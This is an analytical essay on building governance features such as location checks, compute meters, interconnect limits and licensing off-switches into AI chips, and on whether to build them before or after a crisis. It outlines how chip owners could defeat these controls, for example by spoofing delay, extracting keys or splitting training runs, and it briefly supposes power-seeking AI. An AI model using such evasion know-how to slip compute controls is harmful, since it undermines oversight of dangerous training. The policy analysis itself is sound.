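# Building Governance Features into AI Chips Before They Are Needed

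## What governance features in AI chips are and which exist today

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. The best-known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) that Nvidia sells to data centres. A governance feature is a function in the chip, in its firmware (the low-level software that controls it) or in the surrounding hardware that lets an outside party verify or limit how the owner uses the chip. Researchers also call these features hardware-enabled mechanisms. Such a feature might let an export official confirm that a chip is still where its buyer promised to keep it, or disable the chip when a licence expires.

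Chips are a target for governance because they are physical and the advanced ones come from a handful of companies, whereas anyone can easily copy data and algorithms. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists the main companies as Nvidia for design, TSMC of Taiwan for fabrication, and ASML for the machines that fabrication needs. Governments already regulate AI through computing power. The United States restricts exports of the strongest chips to China, and the European Union's AI Act places extra duties on models whose training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, or FLOPs). But Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, observes that regulators depend on computing figures that developers report themselves, and that export controls provide no way to verify who uses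 a chip after the sale.

If chipmakers built governance features before anyone required them, what would governments and the public gain, and what would they lose through the expense, designs that turn out wrong, and somebody's new power over other people's computers?

### The four main functions

Location verification checks where a chip is. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs the number with a secret key that no other chip holds, and the server measures how long the signed reply takes. No signal outruns light, so the delay puts a ceiling on the distance:

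$$d \le \frac{c\,t}{2}$$

Here *t* is the round-trip time and *c* is the speed of light, about 300 km per millisecond. A reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 km of the server, and using several servers narrows the area. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives an example of a coarse question this can answer: confirming that a chip is not in China.

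An owner who slows a chip's replies only makes the chip look further away, and a regulator could treat that as a failed check. A bigger worry is that an owner could speed up the replies by renting a direct fibre line. Servers usually convert delay into distance by assuming that the signal takes a typical indirect internet route, so the chip could look closer than it is. Worse, an owner who extracts the chip's secret key can load it into another machine in the country where the chip is supposed to be.

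Compute metering means counting the operations a chip performs in a way its owner cannot falsify. It would let regulators check compliance with thresholds like the European one without relying only on the developer's word. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU, already counts floating-point operations, memory accesses, traffic on its links and power use, but engineers added those counters for debugging, and the user can reset them. Proposals also differ on what to count. James Petrie, who has published the most detailed licensing designs, favours clock cycles because they are easy to track and hard to tamper with. Other proposals would count several quantities at once, so that a falsified count would not match the others.

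Limits on connections between chips are meant to restrict the scale of training. Developers train the largest models on clusters of many thousands of chips that exchange data at high speed, so a chip that can exchange data quickly with only a few others is of little use for this. O'Gara and colleagues describe two versions. In a "fixed set", the maker assembles chips into a pod, and each chip connects at full speed only to others in the pod. With an "adjustable cap", chips check each other's cryptographic identities before exchanging data, and an authority can raise or lower the number of permitted partners. The adjustable cap makes it easier to replace broken chips, which operators of large clusters do all the time.

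In both versions, an attacker could compromise just a few chips and use them to pass averaged training updates between pods. Training methods that need little communication may also make the limits irrelevant. Ansari cites start-ups that have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds, though it is unclear whether such methods can keep up with frontier training.

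Under offline licensing, a chip works only while it holds a valid signed licence, and it needs no live connection. A licence provider writes a short message containing one chip's identity number, a serial number and an amount of computation, then signs it with a private key. The chip checks the signature against a public key stored in memory that nobody can rewrite. It rejects a licence that names another chip or carries an old serial number, so the owner can neither share licences nor reuse them. A meter counts down the licensed computation, and at zero the chip slows or stops until a new licence arrives. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, have described a scheme in which the chip drops to 1% of its performance. Intel already sells a similar product, On Demand, which unlocks processor functions for customers who pay.

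*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls this function a "pause button", since a government could halt large training runs by declining to renew licences. The halt would be delayed, because chips would keep running until they had used up the licences they already held. Smaller licences would shorten the delay, but owners would have to renew more often. Whoever holds the signing key decides whether to renew, so *Resourced Authority* (2026), a theoretical paper on governing AI agents, locates the authority of the whole scheme in that key.

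### What the functions need underneath

None of these functions works if the owner can forge the chip's answers, so the first requirement is a root of trust, the small protected part of a chip that holds its secret keys and checks everything else. Nvidia burns keys into the H100 at manufacture, and at start-up the hardware accepts only firmware with a valid signature. The chip can then perform attestation, in which it issues a signed statement about its identity and the software it is running. A distant party checks the signature through a chain of certificates that leads back to the manufacturer. Location verification requires little more than a root of trust and attestation.

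Metering and licensing also need counters that survive a power cut and never run backwards. O'Gara and colleagues point out that flash memory keeps its contents without power but is slow and wears out with frequent writing, while a count of operations changes billions of times a second. They suggest keeping the running total in fast memory, copying it to flash perhaps once an hour, and adding a capacitor that stores enough charge for one last copy if the power fails. For rare events, such as the activation of a licence, the chip could permanently burn one tiny fuse each time. A protected clock would stop an owner from stockpiling licences and using them all at once.

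Tamper protection is the weakest of these features at present. Chipmakers designed today's security features mainly for cloud computing, where the user of a chip wants to keep data hidden from the company that runs the machine. In governance, the attacker may be the chip's owner, who has physical access to it for as long as the attack takes. Some protections make an attack harder (tamper-resistant), some leave visible traces of it (tamper-evident), and others react to it, for instance by deleting the keys (tamper-respondent). Much of the research on these protections concerns smart cards and small controllers, whereas an AI chip draws hundreds of watts, and any sealed enclosure has to let that heat out.

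How strong the protection must be depends on the attacker. Ansari distinguishes commercial firms, which would mostly look for flaws in firmware and licence checks; well-funded private groups, which could extract keys from power measurements; and states, which could cut into the silicon itself. Even a state could hardly do that to thousands of chips one at a time. He concludes that the standard should be evidence of tampering that inspectors can find later, as in nuclear safeguards. That seems right for a treaty whose members fear exposure, but it helps less when the owner does not mind being caught, such as a smuggler beyond the reach of inspectors.

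### Where a feature can live

A governance feature can be implemented in software and firmware, in the chip's security processor, or in dedicated circuits. Ansari compares three metering proposals that roughly show the benefits of each option.

The cheapest design reuses the counters that chips already have and changes the code around them. A maker can send this change to chips already in data centres within an ordinary update cycle, if owners install it. But the counters can be accessed through firmware interfaces that the owner controls, and Ansari judges this design the weakest against a determined opponent.

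A separate processor with its own keys and code is harder to subvert. FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee) puts a "guarantee processor" inside a sealed enclosure, where it monitors all instructions and data that pass to and from the AI chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that inspectors could add this processor to existing chips, because it is a distinct component, once somebody has built the parts. Nobody has published how much routing everything through it would slow the chip. Where a chip already contains a security processor, the maker may be able to add functions by updating that processor's code, but only functions that the chip's existing keys and internal connections support.

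Petrie's design has to be built into the chip when it is made, because no update can add it later. It spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each of which controls a piece of essential logic and shuts it down when the allowance reaches zero. Each block would use fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take about 400 million, or half a percent of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari thinks that is too few transistors per block once designers add defences against attackers who read secrets from power use.

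To make a chip, engineers first write a specification, then design the logic, test it in simulation and lay out the physical circuits. They then freeze the design and send it to the factory, a step called tape-out. The factory makes a set of masks, the stencils for the circuits, and prints the first wafers. If the first chips show a fault in the silicon, the company corrects the design and pays for new masks. Another plant packages the working chips with their memory, server makers mount them on boards and in racks, and customers buy them and run them for years. Getting from the first chips to volume production also takes substantial time. Nvidia had chips of its Vera Rubin generation in hand while it was still preparing the production ramp, according to The National CIO Review's *NVIDIA Continues Maximizing on AI Datacenter Growth and Infrastructure Demand*.

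A feature that needs new circuits has to enter the specification, or at the latest the design, before the freeze. If it misses the freeze, it has to wait for the next generation. O'Gara and colleagues assume about two years between generations and a working life of around three years per chip. Even a feature that makes the freeze reaches only new chips, and the older ones in the installed base (all the chips in use at a given moment) stay as they are until their owners retire them. O'Gara and colleagues therefore prefer, where possible, features that makers can retrofit to existing chips.

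### Which features exist

Governance features of a sort are common outside AI. CNAS lists the iPhone's check that blocks unauthorised apps, Google's remote checks for compromised chips in its data centres, and the security module that some video games use to prevent cheating. It adds that commercial versions do not generally withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the hardware.

The most systematic inventory of governance mechanisms for AI chips is Ansari's, from April 2026. He collected 20 mechanisms from the research literature, sorted them into monitoring, verification and enforcement, and placed each on a four-step scale adapted from engineers' technology readiness levels. Some mechanisms occupy two steps because they have an easy version and a hard version.

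| Step | What it means | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working prototypes or products exist | Cloud billing records, power monitoring, physical inspection, export controls |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Location verification in software, chip registries, attestation with commercial technology |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, without a working prototype | On-chip metering, off-switches, licensing in hardware, attestation that resists states |
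| Speculative | A concept without a clear path | Limits on linking chips built into the chip, training runs that several governments must jointly approve |

The measures on the top step rely on inspectors, customs data and billing systems, and none requires a new function in a chip. Most of the mechanisms that Ansari considers central to a multilateral treaty are on the third step. These are metering, off-switches, the FlexHEG design and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model. The exceptions are physical inspection and part of the control over chipmaking equipment, both of which governments could use now. Ansari adopts an estimate that the on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread.

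These ratings come from one author's reading of published work, without a panel of experts, and he took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. Secret or proprietary projects may be further along. The ratings lagged behind the products on at least one point. Ansari wrote that Nvidia's confidential computing, the feature that supplies attestation, did not yet work across several GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes it working across several GPUs on Blackwell, the generation after the H100. The system encrypts the links between GPUs, and a remote party can verify the whole system. Such a system is still far smaller than a training cluster of many thousands of chips.

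Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is monitoring software that customers install. It estimates the location of GPUs from network delay, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, and covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. The trade publication Converge Digest reports that the software runs on Hopper (the H100's generation), Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but that its attestation works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin.

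*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) uses the time a GPU takes to solve cryptographic puzzles as evidence of whether it is busy with a large job. The method needs no trusted hardware, but unlike a meter, it does not keep a tamper-proof total, and how to run the tests without disturbing legitimate work remains an open question. Ansari noted in his survey that nobody had fabricated either the FlexHEG design or Petrie's, and no public prototype of an on-chip meter, licence system or off-switch for AI chips seems to have appeared since.

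The features that advanced had commercial uses, because cloud customers want their data kept confidential and operators want to monitor their fleets. A meter that the chip's owner cannot falsify is harder to sell, but O'Gara and colleagues suggest chip designers as one possible customer. They might use it to stop buyers from filling data centres with cheaper gaming GPUs in breach of the terms of sale.

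## The case for building early

A government might decide within weeks that it needs to limit AI training, but a chip with new circuits takes years to design and then has to replace the older chips in use. If researchers began work on governance features only after the decision, the features would arrive years too late. O'Gara and colleagues conclude that research on these features "cannot be purely reactive".

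They want researchers to develop a set of tools now that governments and AI developers can later use or leave unused. They do not claim that governments will certainly need the features, and they write that researchers today can neither foresee all the uses policymakers might find for them nor judge whether those uses will be desirable. This is an argument from option value, the value of being able to do something later even if one never does it, which is also why people buy fire extinguishers.

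Flexible governance hardware is more useful than specialised hardware when nobody yet knows which rules it will need to enforce. *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposed the FlexHEG design partly because a technology as general as AI is hard to govern. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) explains that authorised parties, or a required number of them acting together, could load new rules into the guarantee processor through firmware updates after the chips were in use. The rule might at first cap the size of a training run, and later require a developer to pass certain safety tests before continuing one. A government could therefore order the hardware before settling on a policy.

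### How the proposals differ

O'Gara and colleagues ask mainly for research. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, goes further and recommends that the United States get the features into every data-centre AI chip under export control. They wrote that strong controls could be urgently needed within several years if the risks kept growing at the pace of 2022 and 2023. With the features already in the chips, governments would not have to use them immediately but could respond quickly to a new threat.

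Under their plan, chipmakers would first send firmware updates to exported chips, adding an early form of operating licence. They would then make chips tamper-evident, which is enough where inspectors can visit occasionally, and harden later generations until inspections matter less. To get the research funded without public money, the Commerce Department would promise chipmakers access to foreign markets if they built in specified security features. Export controls have cut chipmakers' revenue substantially, so the promise could be worth a great deal to them.

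In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a "pause button" that would let governments stop dangerous training runs. They cite a forecast that leading developers could cross critical danger thresholds as early as 2027 or 2028. They concede that neither the political will nor the mature technology exists yet, but they call for planning to start now.

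Their timetable creates a difficulty for the on-chip part of the plan. Even if chipmakers had started when the paper appeared, in September 2025, developing such features and getting them into wide use would take into 2031 by the shortest published estimate. If the forecast is right, the features will arrive too late for the first danger, however fast chipmakers work. The rest of the plan, which includes chip registries, identity checks on buyers and export controls, could be ready sooner. So the case for building hardware early is strongest if the need arises suddenly but several years from now.

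The most drastic proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that works on the risk from superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOPs and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. An appendix on what governments could do today includes research on features that verify a chip's location and the type of work it does, and that allow remote licensing. It also suggests an interagency group in the US government and a partnership with industry to develop the more advanced features.

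But the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would not wait for on-chip features. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips, and any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be in a monitored facility. On-chip features would come later and let owners use their chips for more purposes with fewer inspections. Early research would make this agreement less burdensome, whereas in the CNAS proposal it provides the means of enforcement. If Scher and colleagues are right that their draft would work with today's tools, a government could stop large-scale training without new chip features, but the monitoring would be highly intrusive.

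### Premises that could prove false

The need for these features may come suddenly, but this is a prediction. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), which sets out Petrie's design, gives the example of a leading laboratory discovering that a common way of developing AI produces power-seeking systems that can make bioweapons. A discovery like that could change policy overnight. Capabilities themselves might also jump. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of about seven, roughly two years of ordinary progress in one step. However, O'Gara and colleagues describe dangerous capabilities as limited when they wrote and growing over time. If that growth stays visible and gradual, chipmakers will have some time to react.

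New circuits cannot be made suddenly, but some governance features don't need them. Petrie and colleagues proposed a firmware off-switch that uses the security hardware already in chips, because it would be the fastest to deploy. They accept that a sophisticated physical attack on a single weak point might defeat it, and their stronger design has to wait for future chips. Scher and colleagues point out that owners could also choose not to install the update. Firmware might therefore be enough for a regulator dealing with companies that want to stay legal. Years of preparation are needed mainly for features that must withstand hostile owners.

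*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) argues that if the political will appeared before the hardware, an international body would probably be quick to adopt a "better-than-nothing" interim standard based on existing technology, then work on a permanent one. Aarne and Petrie doubt that commercial security designs would be good enough for the permanent standard, because companies rush them to market and buyers can rarely judge how secure they are. The security functions are also often entangled with the maker's other proprietary circuits, so a government could not easily tell a competitor to copy them.

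Rival governments also have to trust the design. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency planted weaknesses in two encryption standards. A government that suspects the same of a governance chip may want a justification for every design choice, or may insist on a new design developed jointly with its rivals. If the two sides cannot cooperate even that far, each bloc could supply its own security processor, and the device would lock if the two processors disagreed. Making the processors work together would be somewhat complicated, and Aarne and Petrie don't give details. They also suggest sealing the processors inside nested enclosures, each made by a different bloc.

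Hiring more engineers to work in parallel can speed up the engineering, but it is less obvious that money can speed up a review among governments that distrust each other. This seems the best reason for starting before a crisis. Opponents reply that a crisis would bring in so much money and expertise that earlier work would hardly matter. Who is right depends on whether engineering or building trust takes longer, and nobody has yet attempted the international review that would settle the question.

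The argument also assumes that a tool developed now will suit the later need and will do little harm while unused. Either assumption could be wrong, and making the chip reprogrammable addresses only the first.

### The closing window

Ansari gives a different reason for haste, arguing that governments can demand features in AI chips because so few companies make them. Only TSMC, Samsung and Intel produce the most advanced logic chips, and TSMC dominates. CNAS points out that the supply chain lies in a few allied countries, so few governments would have to coordinate to put the features in every cutting-edge AI chip. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so a mandate could exclude the rest of the electronics industry.

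This leverage disappears if chip manufacturing spreads to countries that refuse the mandate. Ansari estimates that it erodes by about 2032 in a pessimistic scenario and lasts until about 2036 in an optimistic one. He expects the most important features to take six to eight years or more to develop and spread. Work begun when he published, in April 2026, would therefore finish between 2032 and 2034 at the earliest, and a two-year delay would move that to between 2034 and 2036. The delayed features would arrive too late in the pessimistic scenario and barely in time in the optimistic one.

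The dates are less reliable than the arithmetic. They mark two scenarios, and Ansari bases them on three trends. Of these, only the spread of manufacturing would weaken a government's power to order features into chips. Cheaper training and training spread over many sites would make the features less useful even if every chipmaker obeyed.

The sources Ansari reviews disagree about China's chip manufacturing. One documents Chinese chips approaching parity with recent Western designs, while another describes China as "generations behind" in key parts of the process, such as the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. A third holds that China is years, if not decades, from building its own supply chain, and that smuggling has so far been small. Ansari also cites a game-theoretic model in which very strict export controls push the rival country to develop its own industry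 faster. Mandatory features that foreign buyers dislike might do the same. In that case, a government would lose its leverage sooner by using it, which weakens the argument for rushing to mandate anything but not the argument for research.

The evidence that training is becoming more efficient is firmer. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of about 700 (3⁶) over six years, the shortest time Ansari allows for the features. A capability that takes 10²⁵ FLOPs today would then take about 1.4 × 10²². If the thresholds in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty stayed the same, that would be far below the threshold for the ban and barely above the one for monitoring. However, O'Gara and colleagues report that frontier developers have been increasing their computation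 more than fourfold a year. If those trends held, a feature that arrived in the 2030s could still catch the largest runs of its day, but it would be too late to contain what today's largest runs can produce.

Distributed training has advanced too. Ansari cites research in which developers spread large-scale training over links with a hundredth of the usual bandwidth, and a decentralised project, INTELLECT-1, whose machines synchronised only once every 38 minutes. Such methods weaken limits on connections and make training harder for inspectors to spot from outside. Compute meters would still work, but a regulator would have to add up readings from many chips and owners. Ansari gives the example of BLOOM, a language model trained with 5.8 × 10²³ FLOPs, which its developers could in theory have presented as 58 separate jobs of 10²² FLOPs each. If distributed training becomes common, location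 checks and cluster limits will become less useful, and meters, which are among the features furthest from ready, will become more important.

The window also matters less for an agreement that China joins. The United States and its allies need concentrated manufacturing to impose features on chips bound for an unwilling buyer. Under a treaty, Beijing could order Huawei to build in the same features, and the spread of manufacturing would mainly mean more factories for inspectors to watch.

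### Whether available verification makes agreements possible

In a 2025 interview, Vice President JD Vance said he did not know whether the United States would consider pausing AI development if the risks became intolerable, because China might not pause as well. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse call this the assurance dilemma. Both sides might prefer an agreement, but neither will risk one if it cannot tell whether the other is complying. Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, but computations leave no physical trace, so inspectors at a data centre could hardly tell what its chips had computed. Chips that produced trustworthy evidence of their own computations would give inspectors a way to check.

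CNAS argues that on-chip mechanisms could "widen the space of possible agreements". This adds to the option-value argument, in which the tools are built early so that they are ready when a government wants them. Having the tools also helps create that demand, because leaders may not propose, or even seriously consider, a deal that nobody could check.

The history of nuclear testing gives some support to building early. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) writes that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete test ban, while the United States wanted seven. The inspections mattered because seismologists could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. The two governments did not agree, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed intrusive checks. The Group of Scientific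 Experts later spent two decades developing and testing monitoring methods that became part of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996.

That agreement appears to have waited partly for better monitoring, but the Cold War had also ended by 1996. Daley stresses that the numbers three and seven, which no seismologist had calculated, came from political judgements about how much uncertainty each government would accept.

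With the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, by contrast, governments agreed on the aim first. Ansari notes that the regime around the treaty took decades to build and still has significant gaps. Its inspectors had an advantage that AI inspectors would lack, because nuclear material is radioactive and chips give off no such signal. Even so, the treaty shows that governments will sometimes commit before they have a satisfactory way to check on one another, and then pay for one.

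Negotiators can also limit an agreement to what they can already check. The 1963 treaty left out underground tests for this reason. SALT II, the 1979 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, relied largely on each side's own satellites and other remote sensors for verification, according to *Inspections Without Inspectors*, a proposal from the Federation of American Scientists. In these cases the available tools affected what the agreement covered more than whether there was one. An AI agreement without on-chip features might likewise cover only what inspectors and satellites can see, such as the size and location of data centres. The features would matter more for rules that allow some training on a cluster and forbid the rest.

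Sceptics doubt that verification is the obstacle to AI arms control. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP 2026), an American defence think tank, argues that Beijing favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat while the United States obeys. Taken alone, this is a reason to want better verification, since a tool that exposed the cheating would remove the advantage. NIPP's other objection, that counting and capping is the wrong logic for AI, is harder to answer. It sees AI as a general-purpose capability whose strategic importance lies in industrial competition over inputs. Governments that share this view would have little reason to accept a cap, however reliable the verification.

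Daley agrees that verification "cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint". A country that expects a lasting monopoly from a small lead has little to gain from giving its rival warning. He also argues that better monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach. Even if each report from a chip reveals little, a series of them may show how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computing base is. The inspected country then restricts access, which leaves more doubt about its compliance, and the other side asks for more access. Early work on governance features would therefore have to limit what the features reveal as well as make them hard to fool. CNAS includes privacy among its design goals, as do Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, but Daley considers it unproven that any system could signal compliance without revealing secrets when the adversary is a state.

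He proposes that countries test candidate systems together before their treaty positions harden. Chipmakers, laboratories, cloud companies and independent scientists would measure what each system can detect, what it leaks and how quickly it gives warning. The nuclear experts took two decades to do this, which he thinks is far too slow for AI, so he suggests short cycles of tests that could start as parallel national exercises or unofficial ones. This would be a cheaper way to build early than putting features into every chip, and it would give negotiators evidence about which features are worth asking for.

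## The case for waiting until a crisis has begun

Daley's tests depend on governments taking an interest before anything has gone badly wrong. Some advocates of slowing AI development instead expect leaders to neglect verification until something frightens them, then strike a deal within weeks and verify it with whatever inspectors, satellites and spies they have. These advocates think advanced hardware would come later, with far more money and staff behind it, so the few specialists working today should spend little time on it. They do want governance features eventually, but they disagree with O'Gara and colleagues and with CNAS about the order of the work.

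### From an emergency meeting to a lasting agreement

Advocates of waiting take as their model the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, when President Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was building nuclear missile sites in Cuba. The crisis lasted thirteen days, and about fifteen people made the main American decisions with incomplete information. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, took three years to negotiate and two more to take effect. They think a president who suddenly became alarmed about superintelligence would have to act as Kennedy did, with no time to set up an agency that understood compute meters.

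They expect a rushed effort lasting two to four weeks. The president would ask the leading American companies to sign a voluntary charter and let the government and one another check that they were complying, while diplomats sought a first deal with China. The aim would be to stop developers before they reached recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, each generation faster than the last.

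The resulting interim deal would last about three months and set strict rules for data centres above a certain size. Presidents can do most of this by executive action, without Congress. Intelligence services, satellites and inspectors would check compliance. Advocates of waiting think this is feasible because probably only a few data centres could host the training runs that matter, and because frightened governments would accept crude and intrusive checks. Negotiators would have the three months to work out a durable agreement with more countries and better verification that uses advanced chip features. Developers would resume work towards superintelligence only once they knew how to do it safely, and if people still wanted it.

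The early checks could be very simple. Large training runs need fast connections between server racks, so an inspector could walk through a data centre and look for the cables. If they were missing, nobody could run a large conventional training job there. The inspector would learn almost nothing about the owner's models, and the chips would not need to resist tampering. The owner could still use the chips for research on better algorithms, and training methods that need little communication would weaken this check, just as they weaken connection limits built into a chip. But an interim check only has to work for a few months, so a method that a state could defeat in a year might be good enough.

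Companies have already accepted voluntary commitments in calmer conditions. According to *A ‘Morally Binding’ White House Accord on AI Safety*, the September 2026 accord relies on companies' internal controls and layers of internal and external review. The proposed charter would demand more because rival companies would have to show one another that they were complying.

### What a year of work is worth

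By one estimate, fewer than 100 people work full time on monitoring and verifying frontier AI. Other descriptions roughly fit that figure. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) refers to "a small group of engineers". More than 100 researchers and engineers attended a one-day meeting on the subject in May, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), but many workshop attendees have other jobs.

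Advocates of waiting think that in a crisis, heavy spending like that of the United States on vaccines during the pandemic could multiply the workforce by a hundred or a thousand. If 100 people work in the field today, a workforce of 10,000 could do a year of their work in less than four days, and one of 100,000 could do it in about nine hours. On these figures, a year of work on a tamper-proof meter today would bring the finished meter forward by less than a week.

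Work that negotiators could use during the scramble is worth much more. Nobody can hire 10,000 people in time to write an inspection procedure for a deal that leaders will sign in three weeks. Advocates of waiting therefore want today's specialists to work on projects that must be finished before or during the scramble, and to leave cryptographic proofs of training and the most secure chip designs until the interim deal is in place.

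The conclusion assumes that newcomers would be as productive as today's specialists and that managers could divide the work among any number of people. The multiplier is a guess, but it doesn't have to be accurate, because even a tenfold increase would let the larger field repeat a year's work in about five weeks.

### Unfamiliar tools

Advocates of waiting also argue that a government would not trust an unfamiliar device at the start of a crisis, even if it worked. Intelligence agencies have decades of experience with satellite images, but a president would have little reason to base a national security decision on a signed message from a chip that his advisers had never tested. If this is right, hardware that researchers finished early would still go unused in the first weeks of a crisis.

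The history of arms control gives some support to waiting, since verification of SALT II relied largely on satellites that both sides already operated. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* credits verification technologies with making extraordinary coordination on nuclear development possible, but Amodo is a verification-hardware firm with an interest in that conclusion.

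However, advocates of waiting concede that governments could use new tools during a crisis if their security agencies had already deployed and understood them. Early work can therefore solve the problem of unfamiliarity. The test-ban seismologists needed two decades, and hiring more people once a crisis has begun cannot make up for lost years of joint testing. If trust is the main obstacle, governments should start testing prototypes well before they need them, even if they leave mass production until later.

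An advocate of waiting could reply that officials have no reason to study such tools until they are worried, and that they won't trust a prototype nobody in government has examined. This is a fair objection to researchers working alone, but it is weaker against Daley's proposal, which would involve national laboratories and chipmakers from the start.

### Help from AI

AI systems might do much of the engineering by the time a crisis comes. Today's labour would then be worth even less by comparison, since there would be more engineers and they would have help from AI.

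Faster design does not necessarily mean faster delivery. In EEWorld's *Putting hardware AI to the test, Part 3*, Brian Neff, an engineer at the test-equipment company Liquid Instruments, says that if AI produces designs ten times faster but the checking process stays the same, the bottleneck has only moved or grown worse. If designing a chip feature and testing it each took a year, a tenfold speed-up in design would cut the total from 24 months to just over 13.

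Neff also thinks AI could improve the testing by suggesting failures that engineers overlooked and by freeing their time for checking. But he wants AI-generated systems to face extra scrutiny, as a new engineer would, until they have a record of working well. He is writing about ordinary test equipment, while governance chips would also have to satisfy a rival government. Beijing might examine a design even more closely if an American company's AI had written it.

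### What money cannot hurry

The most obvious reply to the argument that more resources will be available later is that extra money does not speed up fabrication proportionally. It could pay for several competing designs at once and for priority at the factory, but engineers would still have to wait for wafers, test them, and wait again if they found a fault. Even if a heavily funded emergency programme cut development time to zero, the features would still need the four years that Ansari allows for them to spread.

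If only a few data centres matter, a government that waited could still act in much less than four years once the parts existed. It could replace only the chips in those data centres, or attach separate guarantee processors to the chips already there. But nobody has made the parts yet, and the number of data centres that matter would grow in the meantime as training became more efficient and smaller sites could host a dangerous run.

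The length of the interim deal is a harder problem. The deal would last three months, and even the low end of Ansari's range for development is 18 months. Advocates of waiting would probably say that governments could renew the deal and keep the inspectors in place until better tools were ready. They could also say that a durable agreement might start with firmware and human inspection, and add new chips later.

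Renewal might work, but it would be expensive. David (in Somerville) (2026) notes in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down, and that verification tools would let owners turn them back on. He says he is not an expert, but his description matches the intrusive early stage of Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. Until the tools were ready, owners could not use their chips for permitted work, and companies would press their governments to abandon the deal.

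Crude checks would also limit the rules that a renewed deal could contain. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) gives the example of states that need to verify that developers deploy powerful models widely only after someone has evaluated the risks to international security. A satellite can show that a data centre is running, but not which model is running there or whether anyone has tested it.

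Cheating also becomes more dangerous as the months pass. One estimate from advocates of waiting is that China would need roughly 10 to 14 months to reach the point where American developers had stopped. If inspectors missed a violation for three months, the United States would lose part of its lead, and if they missed it for 18 months, the whole lead could be gone. The interim checks would therefore have to become stronger with each renewal, long before a new chip could help.

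Another reply is that an organisation can't scale up expertise that nobody has yet. If there were 100 specialists, each would have to teach 100 people if 10,000 newcomers joined, or 1,000 if 100,000 did. The three months could easily pass before the new staff agreed on what to build.

Advocates of waiting, however, predict an even steeper rise in senior staff, including people with decades of experience in arms control, in defending systems against hostile states, and in attacking systems to find their flaws. Chip companies also employ many experienced designers. This weakens the objection but does not remove it, because these people have never worked on this problem together. They would need a specification, a working prototype and a record of failed approaches. A small team could prepare all of this beforehand, and its value would be much greater than the labour it saved.

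The arithmetic about person-years is therefore persuasive for work that thousands of people can do side by side, such as writing software or checking proofs, but not for steps that must be done in sequence. A team that makes a test chip, lets attackers break it and then corrects the design learns things that a crash programme would otherwise need many months to learn. Nobody appears to have done this yet for either of the leading designs.

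### What both sides want now

The two sides' priorities overlap considerably. People who would wait for a crisis want usable attestation now, as well as a record of which chips have gone where, ways to monitor data centres by satellite and by their heat, and agreed procedures for inspectors. Those who would build early could support all of these, and CNAS's plan also begins with firmware for existing chips. The two sides disagree about building meters, off-switches and licensing into hardware, which still needs research.

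Advocates of waiting also want preparation that has little to do with chips. They suggest prizes to attract experts from intelligence, hardware design and arms control, a catalogue of existing government tools, and a memo ready for the first emergency meeting at the White House. Some people who accept the crisis model doubt that this work would take more than a few weeks. If they are right, the specialists would soon have time for the harder hardware problems anyway.

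The amount of advance work needed also depends on the policy. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are unsure whether slowing AI would do more good than harm, but they warn that their preferred way to slow it will be impossible without preparation now. They would set thresholds for when automated AI research becomes dangerous, then give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading existing AI. Checking that a company had done this would require much more detailed information than checking that a data centre had closed.

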